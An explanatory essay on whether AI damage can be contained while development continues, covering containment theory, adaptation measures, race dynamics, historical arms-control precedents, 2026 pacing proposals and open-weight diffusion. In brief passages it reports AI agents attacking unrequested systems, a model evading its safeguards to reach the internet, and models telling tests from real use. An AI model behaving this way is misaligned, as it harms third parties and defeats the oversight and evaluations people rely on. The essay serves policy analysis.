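# Can the damage from AI be contained if its development cannot be stopped or slowed?

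## What does it mean to contain the damage of AI instead of stopping it?

Containing the damage of artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping the harm it causes within limits that society can bear while companies and governments go on building more capable systems. Some people want to stop AI development for good, while others want to pause it or slow the rate at which capabilities improve. Slowing it by agreement or law so that safety work can keep up is called pacing. Many people in AI policy doubt that any of this will happen. If they are right, the question is whether people can still keep the harm bearable by limiting access to dangerous capabilities, building defences, making rules and repairing what breaks.

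(Engineers also speak of containing a single AI system, by confining it inside a test environment. That is a different subject.)

The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines them by what they can do rather than by a fixed size or computing budget, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. A company deploys a model when it puts it to use, whether publicly or only within the company. A capability diffuses as it spreads from its first developer to many users. Diffusion is hardest to undo with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall such a model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

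The harms differ in who, if anyone, intends them. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses AI to cause. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reserves the phrase "loss of control scenario" for the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Some harms, such as mass unemployment, fit neither category because they can occur even if nobody misuses AI and every system does what the people responsible for it want.

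### Suleyman's containment problem

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, and the writer Michael Bhaskar made containment the central idea of their book *The Coming Wave* (2023). They define it as the "ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". This is much more ambitious than keeping damage bearable, because it means controlling the technology itself. They use the term "containment problem" for the tendency of technologies to spread widely, in waves, and to have effects that nobody can predict or control. They argue that almost every foundational technology has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread everywhere, and that its makers lose control of it. In the chapter on the problem, released by the publisher as *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), they write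 that the designers of the atomic bomb could no more prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford could prevent a car accident.

Some technologies are easier to contain than others. To tell them apart, Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an essay taken from the book, asks whether a technology has one purpose or many, whether it is made of atoms or software, how fast its price is falling, whether it can run without human oversight, whether it has substitutes, and how large an advantage it gives a country over its rivals. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed. Chemical weapons are easier to renounce because they give little advantage. AI is hard to contain by nearly all these criteria. The main exception is hardware, since advanced chips require rare machines and rare knowledge, but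 Suleyman thinks this helps only in the near term.

Suleyman and Bhaskar conclude that containment "is not, on the face of it, possible", but insist that it must be because they find both alternatives intolerable. Someone may cause a catastrophe with dangerous tools that spread freely, or states may end up watching everyone all the time to prevent one. They call the way between these outcomes a narrow path and propose ten steps for staying on it. The first three are safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme, outside audits of AI systems, and the use of choke points in the chip supply to gain time. The next three call for critics who build technology themselves, companies that answer to more than profit, and governments with their own technical skill. The last four are international treaties, a culture of admitting failure, popular movements, and enough coherence for all the steps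 to work together. The choke points are meant to slow development, so anyone who assumes it will continue at full speed has to do without them.

The main criticism of Suleyman's book is that it recommends containment after showing that containment is unworkable. In *AI's Wave*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024) estimate that three-quarters of the book argues that containment is "not possible", and they call many of its remedies naive. Their best example is the book's comparison of AI safety to the Apollo program. Putting a man on the moon was hard, but everybody could tell what success would look like. They think AI safety is more like ending poverty, for which money and engineers are not enough. In *The Coming Wave*, a review of the book for Air University, Air Force captain Brad Worley objects that Suleyman calls for containment after showing that past attempts mostly failed, including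 the Ottoman Empire's effort to restrict the printing press. Suleyman himself admits, as Kirkus Reviews notes, that any of his proposals would be extremely hard to carry out.

The criticism is fair, but it applies much more to controlling a technology than to controlling its damage. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman's example of success was aircraft, which a very strict licensing regime has made extraordinarily safe. Aviation still spread across the world, so it wasn't contained in the sense of his glossary, but regulators held down the number of people it killed. Joshua Huminski, a national security analyst, drew the distinction in Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* (2023). He wrote that, given the rivalry between states and the paralysis of domestic politics, the damage may be the only thing anyone can contain. His one example was government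 help for people who have lost their jobs to AI, which arrives after the harm is done. Containing damage would offer little hope if it meant only help of that kind.

### The chain from a new capability to its harm

There is room to act at several points between a new AI capability and the damage it causes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides this path into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive emails written to fool a particular person. The example starts at the use stage, but the two earlier stages are easy to fill in.

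1. **Development.** A company trains a general-purpose model that writes fluent, convincing text.
2. **Diffusion.** The model becomes available to many people, by subscription or by download, and one of them is a cybercriminal.
3. **Use.** The criminal has the model turn out tailored emails to the employees of an arms manufacturer.
4. **Initial harm.** One employee is taken in, and the criminal gets into the firm's confidential files.
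5. **Impact.** The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people die who would otherwise have lived.

The gap between the last two stages matters a great deal because the firm or the government can still act to limit the harm. For example, what they do after a file is stolen can affect whether anyone dies.

People can step in before each stage. Bernardi and colleagues call a measure capability-modifying if it changes which AI capabilities exist or who can get them, so these measures belong to the first two stages. Later measures are adaptation, meaning changes elsewhere in society that reduce the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. There are three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence keeps it from succeeding, and remedy limits what follows if it does succeed.

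| Measure | Acts just before | In the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Development (capability-modifying) | The capability exists | The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, or makes its text easier to recognise as machine-written |
| Diffusion (capability-modifying) | The capability reaches many users | The company keeps the model on its own servers and cuts off customers who break its terms |
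| Avoidance (adaptation) | The harmful use | Firms make the names and addresses of their staff harder to find; courts punish offenders reliably enough to deter others |
| Defence (adaptation) | The initial harm | Staff learn to spot phishing, software flags suspect emails, and opening the most sensitive files takes a colleague's approval |
| Remedy (adaptation) | The impact | The firm has planted false documents among the real ones; the government gives experts reasons not to go and work for the buyer |

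Although a court acts only after a crime, punishment is mainly useful as a threat to people who have not yet decided whether to commit one. Remedies need preparation as much as defences do. The firm has to prepare the planted documents long before the theft, even though they only become useful after it.

Bernardi and colleagues expect the measures in the first two rows to become less effective, which is a reason not to rely on them alone. The cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling, so the number of actors a government would have to supervise keeps growing. Some developers will release models without safeguards, and thieves may steal models from the rest. Restrictions also hinder beneficial uses. A model that has unlearned virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a scientist working on a cure. Capability-modifying measures still have some value, and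 the paper recommends one of them, staged release to gradually larger groups, because it gives everyone else time to adapt.

The chain also fits harms that nobody intends. In the paper's example of lost control, institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem to do better than people. The initial harm is that important decisions are made without effective human oversight, and the impact is whatever those decisions cause, up to catastrophe. The proposed remedy is to remove the harmful systems from these roles, which assumes that someone still has the power to do so.

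The framework proves little, since it explicitly does not assess how likely the threats are or how good the suggested measures are. But it can help find gaps. For example, a society that trains staff to spot phishing but has no usable plan for responding to a break-in has covered one row of the table and left another empty.

### Three questions for each kind of harm

The chain leads to three questions that apply to a cyberattack, an engineered disease, a runaway AI agent or a wave of lay-offs. Is there warning? Can defences be in place before the capability spreads? Can society recover if the defences fail?

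Bernardi and colleagues mention several sources of warning, including reports of large training runs before a model exists, tests for dangerous capabilities before its release, and data on use and records of incidents afterwards. Earlier warning leaves more time to prepare defences. For example, DARPA and ARPA-H, two American research agencies, funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. But the testing has become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous capability.

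Whether defences can contain the damage depends partly on whether they can be built between a clear warning and the time the capability becomes widely available, a period some researchers call the adaptation buffer. Knowing what to do does not ensure that it is done in time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Containment also depends on whether the capability helps attackers or defenders more, which is called the offence-defence balance. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help both people who want to fix them and people who want to break in.

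Recovery is part of resilience, a society's capacity to adapt to, withstand and recover from harm. Bengio and colleagues list measures against cyberattacks such as two-step logins that keep intruders out, divided networks that stop an infection from spreading across them, and offline backups that let a victim rebuild without paying a ransom. These measures had a track record before AI, but Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI-related harm.

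Strength in one of warning, defence or recovery can make up for weakness in another. A company that didn't see an attack coming may still be running again within days if its backups are sound. But some damage cannot be reversed, and an extreme loss of control rules out recovery by definition. In those cases, containment depends entirely on warning and on defences that work.

### What "feasible" depends on

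Even if the answer to all three questions is yes, containment might still not be feasible, because someone has to pay for every measure. The benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single company or agency has much reason to fund it, and AI developers bear only part of the harm from the risks they create. Bengio and colleagues find that the known funding for resilience is small compared with investment in AI. Grants from the UK AI Security Institute for protecting societal systems total at most £4 million, while Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged much more than the institute, $25 billion, but that pledge also covers causes other than resilience.

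The need to protect liberty is a second limit on containment. A state that read every message and inspected every computer might well stop a good deal of misuse, but Suleyman and Bhaskar count such a surveillance state as a failure in its own right. The pressure towards surveillance grows as AI spreads. Supervising a few large companies is ordinary regulation, but once small groups can train dangerous models, regulators have to watch them too, which Bernardi and colleagues call undesirable as well as difficult. If containment works only by such means, few people would accept it as feasible.

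Containing the damage also requires deciding how much harm is bearable, which measurement alone cannot settle. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) tried to assess how ready a country is for AI-aided cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. It looked for indicators of the country's exposure, its ability to respond in the first days, and its long-term adjustment. A trial on Australia found specific weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity. The trial could not establish whether the country's resilience was adequate, because nobody has defined an adequate level. The paper adds that attitudes to risk differ between communities and cultures.

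People have already drawn that line for older technologies. Britain kept the car but introduced speed limits and road safety campaigns. Pedestrian deaths fell, and the country tolerates the deaths that remain. AI will need a separate line for each kind of harm, since what makes one bearable may not help with another. Compensation cannot make up for a death in an epidemic, for example, whereas Bernardi and colleagues observe that a worker who loses a job to AI could end up financially better off than before if the compensation were generous enough.

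## Is it true that AI development cannot be stopped or slowed?

The belief that nobody can stop AI development often combines three claims: that it cannot be stopped permanently, that it cannot be paused, and that it cannot be slowed. A permanent stop would require every country able to train a frontier model to take part for decades. A pause would have to hold for only months or years. Slowing would require even less, since companies would still build better models but take longer to do it. The world might therefore manage to slow AI development even if it cannot stop it permanently.

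The best-known attempt at a pause failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No major lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

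The failure of the 2023 call for a pause is weaker evidence than it looks that AI development cannot be paused. The signers wanted a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify it, and many of the people they were asking saw no use for one. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compares the exercise to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable.

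### The race argument

People who think restraint is hopeless usually have a race in mind. Suppose the United States and China can each slow down or race ahead. The numbers below rank the four outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking listed first.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The US does better by racing whether China slows (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

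President Trump's view in September 2026 was close to the one in the table. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he said the US was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins". Companies face a similar choice among themselves, and their leads are short. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the American labs are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

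The result depends on the payoffs, though, and people disagree about those. The table assumes that each country would most like to race while the other holds back. Someone who thinks the technology itself is the main danger would rather see both countries slow down than win alone, which swaps the 3s and the 4s. Each country should then slow if it expects its rival to slow, and race if it expects its rival to race. Both countries slowing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

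The complaint that "AI is inevitable" is a self-fulfilling claim holds only with the swapped payoffs. Under those payoffs, a government that believes its rival will never slow down has a good reason to race, and its racing then confirms the rival's fears. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar that a slowdown can work only when each side expects the other to join in. But with the payoffs in the table, a government has reason to race whatever it believes about its rival, and persuading each side that the other means well would only make racing more tempting.

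Verification can change the result even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose the two countries agree to slow down, and each has a probability *p* of catching the other if it cheats. A country that catches its rival starts racing again, which leaves both with 2. If the numbers are treated as amounts rather than just ranks, cheating brings an average of 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*, while keeping the agreement brings 3. Cheating is therefore the worse choice once *p* is above one half. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, however, *p* has to be above seven eighths. So the more decisive people expect a lead in AI to be, the better the inspections have to be. They also have to be fast, since catching a cheat is of little use after it has built up the lead.

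Nobody has inspections like that yet. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Anton Leicht raises the more basic problem that the industry has not agreed on what to verify. A rule could limit the capabilities of models, the computing power used to develop them, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones. Inspectors would need different access to check each kind of limit.

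Falling training costs make it harder to stop, pause or slow AI development. The problem is most serious for a permanent stop, which would have to cover more groups, and smaller ones, every year. Falling costs matter much less for a one-year pause, or for a limit on how fast the frontier advances, which would have to cover only the few companies at the frontier.

Competition law is another obstacle. Rival companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law even if their motive is safety. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Leicht and Singer mention the view that the president could use antitrust law to stop the industry from coordinating. This is the easiest of the obstacles to remove, because Congress could pass an exemption or order every company to slow down, which would make an agreement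 unnecessary.

### Why restraint might be possible

The best argument that AI development can be stopped or slowed is based on its need for specialised hardware. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and of the superintelligence that might follow. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) points out that the only known way to make such systems requires enormous amounts of computation on scarce, expensive chips. In that sense, he says, not building them is easy. A large data centre can't be moved across a border in seconds as software can, and inspectors can count its chips.

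The supply chain for those chips also depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has had no commercial rival for the most precise kind. A few governments acting together could therefore control most of the supply, but that control may not last. Suleyman expects control over hardware to help only in the near term, and export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply.

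Aguirre thinks chips could be easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build security into them, as they already do with phones that stop working when stolen. A chip could report its location or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. It could also need a new licence after a set amount of computation, so a regulator could switch it off by not renewing the licence. These features would raise the *p* in the calculation above. But they would not affect chips already installed without them, and a government would have to trust that its rival had not built a secret stock of such chips.

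Aguirre accepts that there is a race and that it makes stopping alone very difficult. He concludes that governments must stop the companies and then make agreements to stop each other. He would reserve prohibition mainly for a runaway development of superintelligence, and have institutions manage the powerful general systems that already exist. The prohibition would have to be international, since a developer can get around a local one by moving.

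Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think people underestimate how good governments are at holding technology back. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, lists things that governments restrict, including new drugs, housing, nuclear power and even hairdressing, for which every American state requires a licensing exam. Yudkowsky and Soares think much of this regulation goes too far, but they argue that a society that can delay useful medicines by mistake can also deliberately hold up superintelligence. Their proposed ban would leave current chatbots alone and allow medical AI under supervision, and better verification would let more activities continue.

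These examples refute the claim that regulation never works, because a determined government can slow down an industry within its own borders, but most of them don't show that rivals can stop together, as Yudkowsky and Soares need them to. An American state can license hairdressers without giving China an advantage. When the US made nuclear power plants slow and expensive to build, other countries went on building them. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the rivals are mistaken about what they would gain, because nobody benefits from winning a race to a machine that kills everyone. If governments came to believe that, the race argument would fail. But they would have to believe it before the machine existed, on the basis of an argument that many experts reject.

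The US government has shown that it can restrict leading AI developers. In June 2026, two of America's most capable models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of US government action, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The action affected only American companies and concerned the use of finished models, not the training of new ones.

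### Four older cases of restraint

Governments have tried to hold back dangerous technologies before, with mixed results.

**Nuclear weapons.** In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every other country has promised not to acquire them, and international inspectors track their nuclear material. The system has mostly held because bomb fuel is hard to make and possible to measure, and because many countries could rely on the protection of a nuclear ally. It failed to stop governments that were determined to get the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. The treaty also didn't stop countries that already had nuclear weapons from building more, and by the mid-1980s the US and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000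 warheads between them.

**Biological weapons.** The US unilaterally gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 governments agreed on a convention that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Most other countries seem to have complied with the ban, probably because these weapons are unreliable on a battlefield and most armies did not want them much.

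**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out CFCs and similar chemicals, and they have eliminated nearly all of them. Substitutes made this affordable, rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists can also detect cheating easily by measuring the gases in the air far from any factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

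**Human cloning.** After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human beings. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, yet no birth of a cloned person has been confirmed. The procedure is dangerous, few people want it, and no country would gain power from it. Researchers did continue to clone human embryos to obtain stem cells, which had a medical use. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo, against altering the genes of future children, when he announced the birth of gene-edited twins. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

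AI would be harder to stop or slow than most of these technologies. Countries gave up cloning and CFCs without losing much, whereas AI offers the prospect of large military and commercial gains and has no obvious substitute. Some AI work would also be easier to inspect than the rest. A huge training run resembles uranium enrichment, since it needs scarce equipment in a large building that uses a great deal of power. Improving an algorithm is more like work on a pathogen, which a small team can do in an ordinary-looking laboratory.

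The nuclear case is probably the closest precedent for AI, and it supports a modest conclusion. Governments slowed the spread of the bomb and kept the number of nuclear powers small, but the leading powers still raced each other for decades. Even they accepted some limits. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers, which each could count by satellite, but both then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on what inspectors can count tends to push effort into what they can't, and the latest proposals for AI have the same problem.

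### The proposals of 2026

By September 2026, the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In his essay that month, Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed pacing in three steps: outside evaluators with permanent access to each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with China. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

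Parekh writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours, as did Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Leicht and Singer also mention a statement in which nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies asked for the tools to pace automated AI development deliberately.

The two governments that mattered most rejected calls to slow down. Trump said slowing down would let China catch up, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as fearmongering. China had some reason to be suspicious. Amodei wanted to coordinate with it while keeping export controls on chips, and he had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. To China, this could easily look like a request to stay behind. Singer thinks the refusal reflects geopolitics more than a settled position, and that it may change as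 Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), welcomes a hotline that the White House has since set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is much less than an agreement on speed, but it requires some of the same trust.

#### What the companies did alone

Two companies slowed down without waiting for an agreement, although under the simple version of the race argument they should not. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to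 safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

These steps are small. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend the period. Comparing that with Anthropic's 14-day wait gives a rough idea of how much more the company would do if its rivals had to do the same. Not every rival slowed down either. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

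Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development stopped, finds the 14-day wait absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six waits of 14 days would then give the world 84 more days. He had earlier compared the proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. The objection is that the rivals would carry on, but Häggström's side wants a company to stop partly to warn everyone else, and the race table does not allow for a move that changes how others see the payoffs.

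#### Limits on capability and how to measure them

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of waiting periods. A company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The race argument depends on the answers to three questions that the proposal leaves open, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*: where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, and what would happen to one that did not.

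They did suggest a yardstick, perplexity. Before a model learns to follow instructions, its developers train it to predict the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions remain. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the drawback of showing competitors where OpenAI stands. It also quotes a researcher who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

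Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work together, but he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that perplexity takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. It therefore misses much of what makes them capable. He also argues that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Limits on missile launchers similarly pushed countries to improve what the limits didn't cover.

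In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. He used 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit a line predicting a model's score on a broad index of capabilities from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If this carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov is not sure it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could well be smaller, since companies under a cap would put all their effort into the methods it does not cover. Companies could also game the cap, and Ivanov gives the extreme example of a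 model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is.

Halving the speed would still be a large slowdown, and a regulator does not have to rely on one number. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures are closer to what people worry about but harder for an outsider to check.

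#### Who should set the pace

Some critics object less to the slowdown than to the people proposing it. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and believes that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks it is a mistake to let an industry design its own regulation. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic will revise them if they get in its way. He says outside monitors work in banking because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objects to the head of a company taking on foreign policy and accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it.

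Karpf's criticism seems to me mistaken only if it is taken as an argument against slowing.

It is a good reason for a legislature to set the pace, with power to punish companies that exceed it. That would also deal with the antitrust problem and keep careful companies from losing ground to careless domestic competitors.

### How far the premise holds

In his November essay, Amodei insists that AI development has to slow down but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first bears on feasibility, and it applies to a pause that China does not join. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.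 So even for Amodei, a pause is infeasible because of particular obstacles that governments might remove.

At present, AI development probably cannot be stopped permanently. Rival powers have never permanently given up a technology they expected to gain this much from, and falling costs would make a ban harder to enforce every year. A treaty between the US and China that let inspectors into data centres and survived a few years of mistrust would be strong evidence that a permanent stop is possible. So would a disaster that convinced both governments that winning the race was worth nothing. But a stop would become nearly impossible if developers learned to train frontier models on small, scattered groups of ordinary chips.

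A pause is a harder case. Frontier training still depends on large data centres and scarce chips, so the US could halt it at home, and OpenAI has already paused some of its own training. But the US and China lack a way to check on each other, and the will to try. The best evidence that a global pause is feasible would be a trial in which each country detected the other's large training runs without learning its secrets. Discovering a large run that everyone had missed would count heavily against it. Even a successful pause could achieve less than hoped, because chips and ideas would accumulate during it and companies might advance quickly when it ended.

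The claim that nobody can slow AI development is the weakest of the three. Two leading companies have delayed their own work, and a law covering a handful of American companies could slow development further without China's consent, though the size of the American lead limits how much. It is less clear that the frontier as a whole has slowed, since a rival may use the time to catch up. Regular figures from every leading company on its models' perplexity and the share of its research done by AI would help settle this. If progress continued at the same speed after several companies had held back, the claim would be much stronger than it is today.

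## How long does a dangerous capability stay in few hands?

Slowing frontier development would delay new capabilities but do little to stop existing ones from spreading. Only a few companies can afford to build the best model of the day, but others can match it later for much less money, and eventually one of them publishes its model. Most recent estimates are that a model anyone can download catches up in three to seven months.

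### Why old capabilities get cheaper

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that anyone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. The best model still becomes more expensive to train, because frontier companies put the savings into larger training runs and increase their spending as well.

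Suppose a capability costs *C* to train today and the cost falls by a factor of *k* every year. Someone with a budget of *B* can then afford it after ln(*C*/*B*)/ln(*k*) years. The waits for a capability that costs $100 million today are as follows.

| Budget | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
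| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 4 years |

A higher starting price adds little to the wait. If the capability had cost $1 billion, a group with $1 million would wait 2.1 years longer in the first case and one year longer in the second. The first developer also benefits from falling costs. If it still spends $100 million when that group can match its original $100 million model, it gets a new model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

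In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a researcher and former OpenAI board member, separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target wants to watch or limit the most advanced systems, whatever they can do, so it can concentrate on the few companies with the largest computing clusters. A government with a fixed-capability target wants to keep a particular ability out of the wrong hands, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, and it has to watch more people every year as that ability spreads. Misuse is mostly a problem of the second kind, since a terrorist who can engineer smallpox with an older model does not need the latest one.

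Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with mines and enrichment plants, but would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs never became that easy to make. But AI that once needed a world-class computing cluster, she writes, can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

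### How a release or a theft ends the wait

The table assumes that every newcomer has to train its own model. If the first developer publishes the weights, nobody else has to pay for training, and the group with $1 million doesn't have to wait. It pays only to run the model, which is cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let several models attack a simulated company network, using up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. With two open-weight Chinese models, it cost an estimated $46 (Z.ai's GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) at advertised prices.

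A release is also permanent, since the developer can't recall the model. Theft gives the thief the capability just as abruptly, and it may be worse for everyone else because the thief can keep it secret from defenders, who would know about a public release.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing it, by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of building GLM-5.2 this way from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suspicion remains unproven. If the suspicion is right, competitors are using the leaders' own products to catch up faster than falling costs alone would allow.

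### The measured lag

The most recent general figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, took the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of capabilities and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so the figure for any single date depends a lot on when the last release was.

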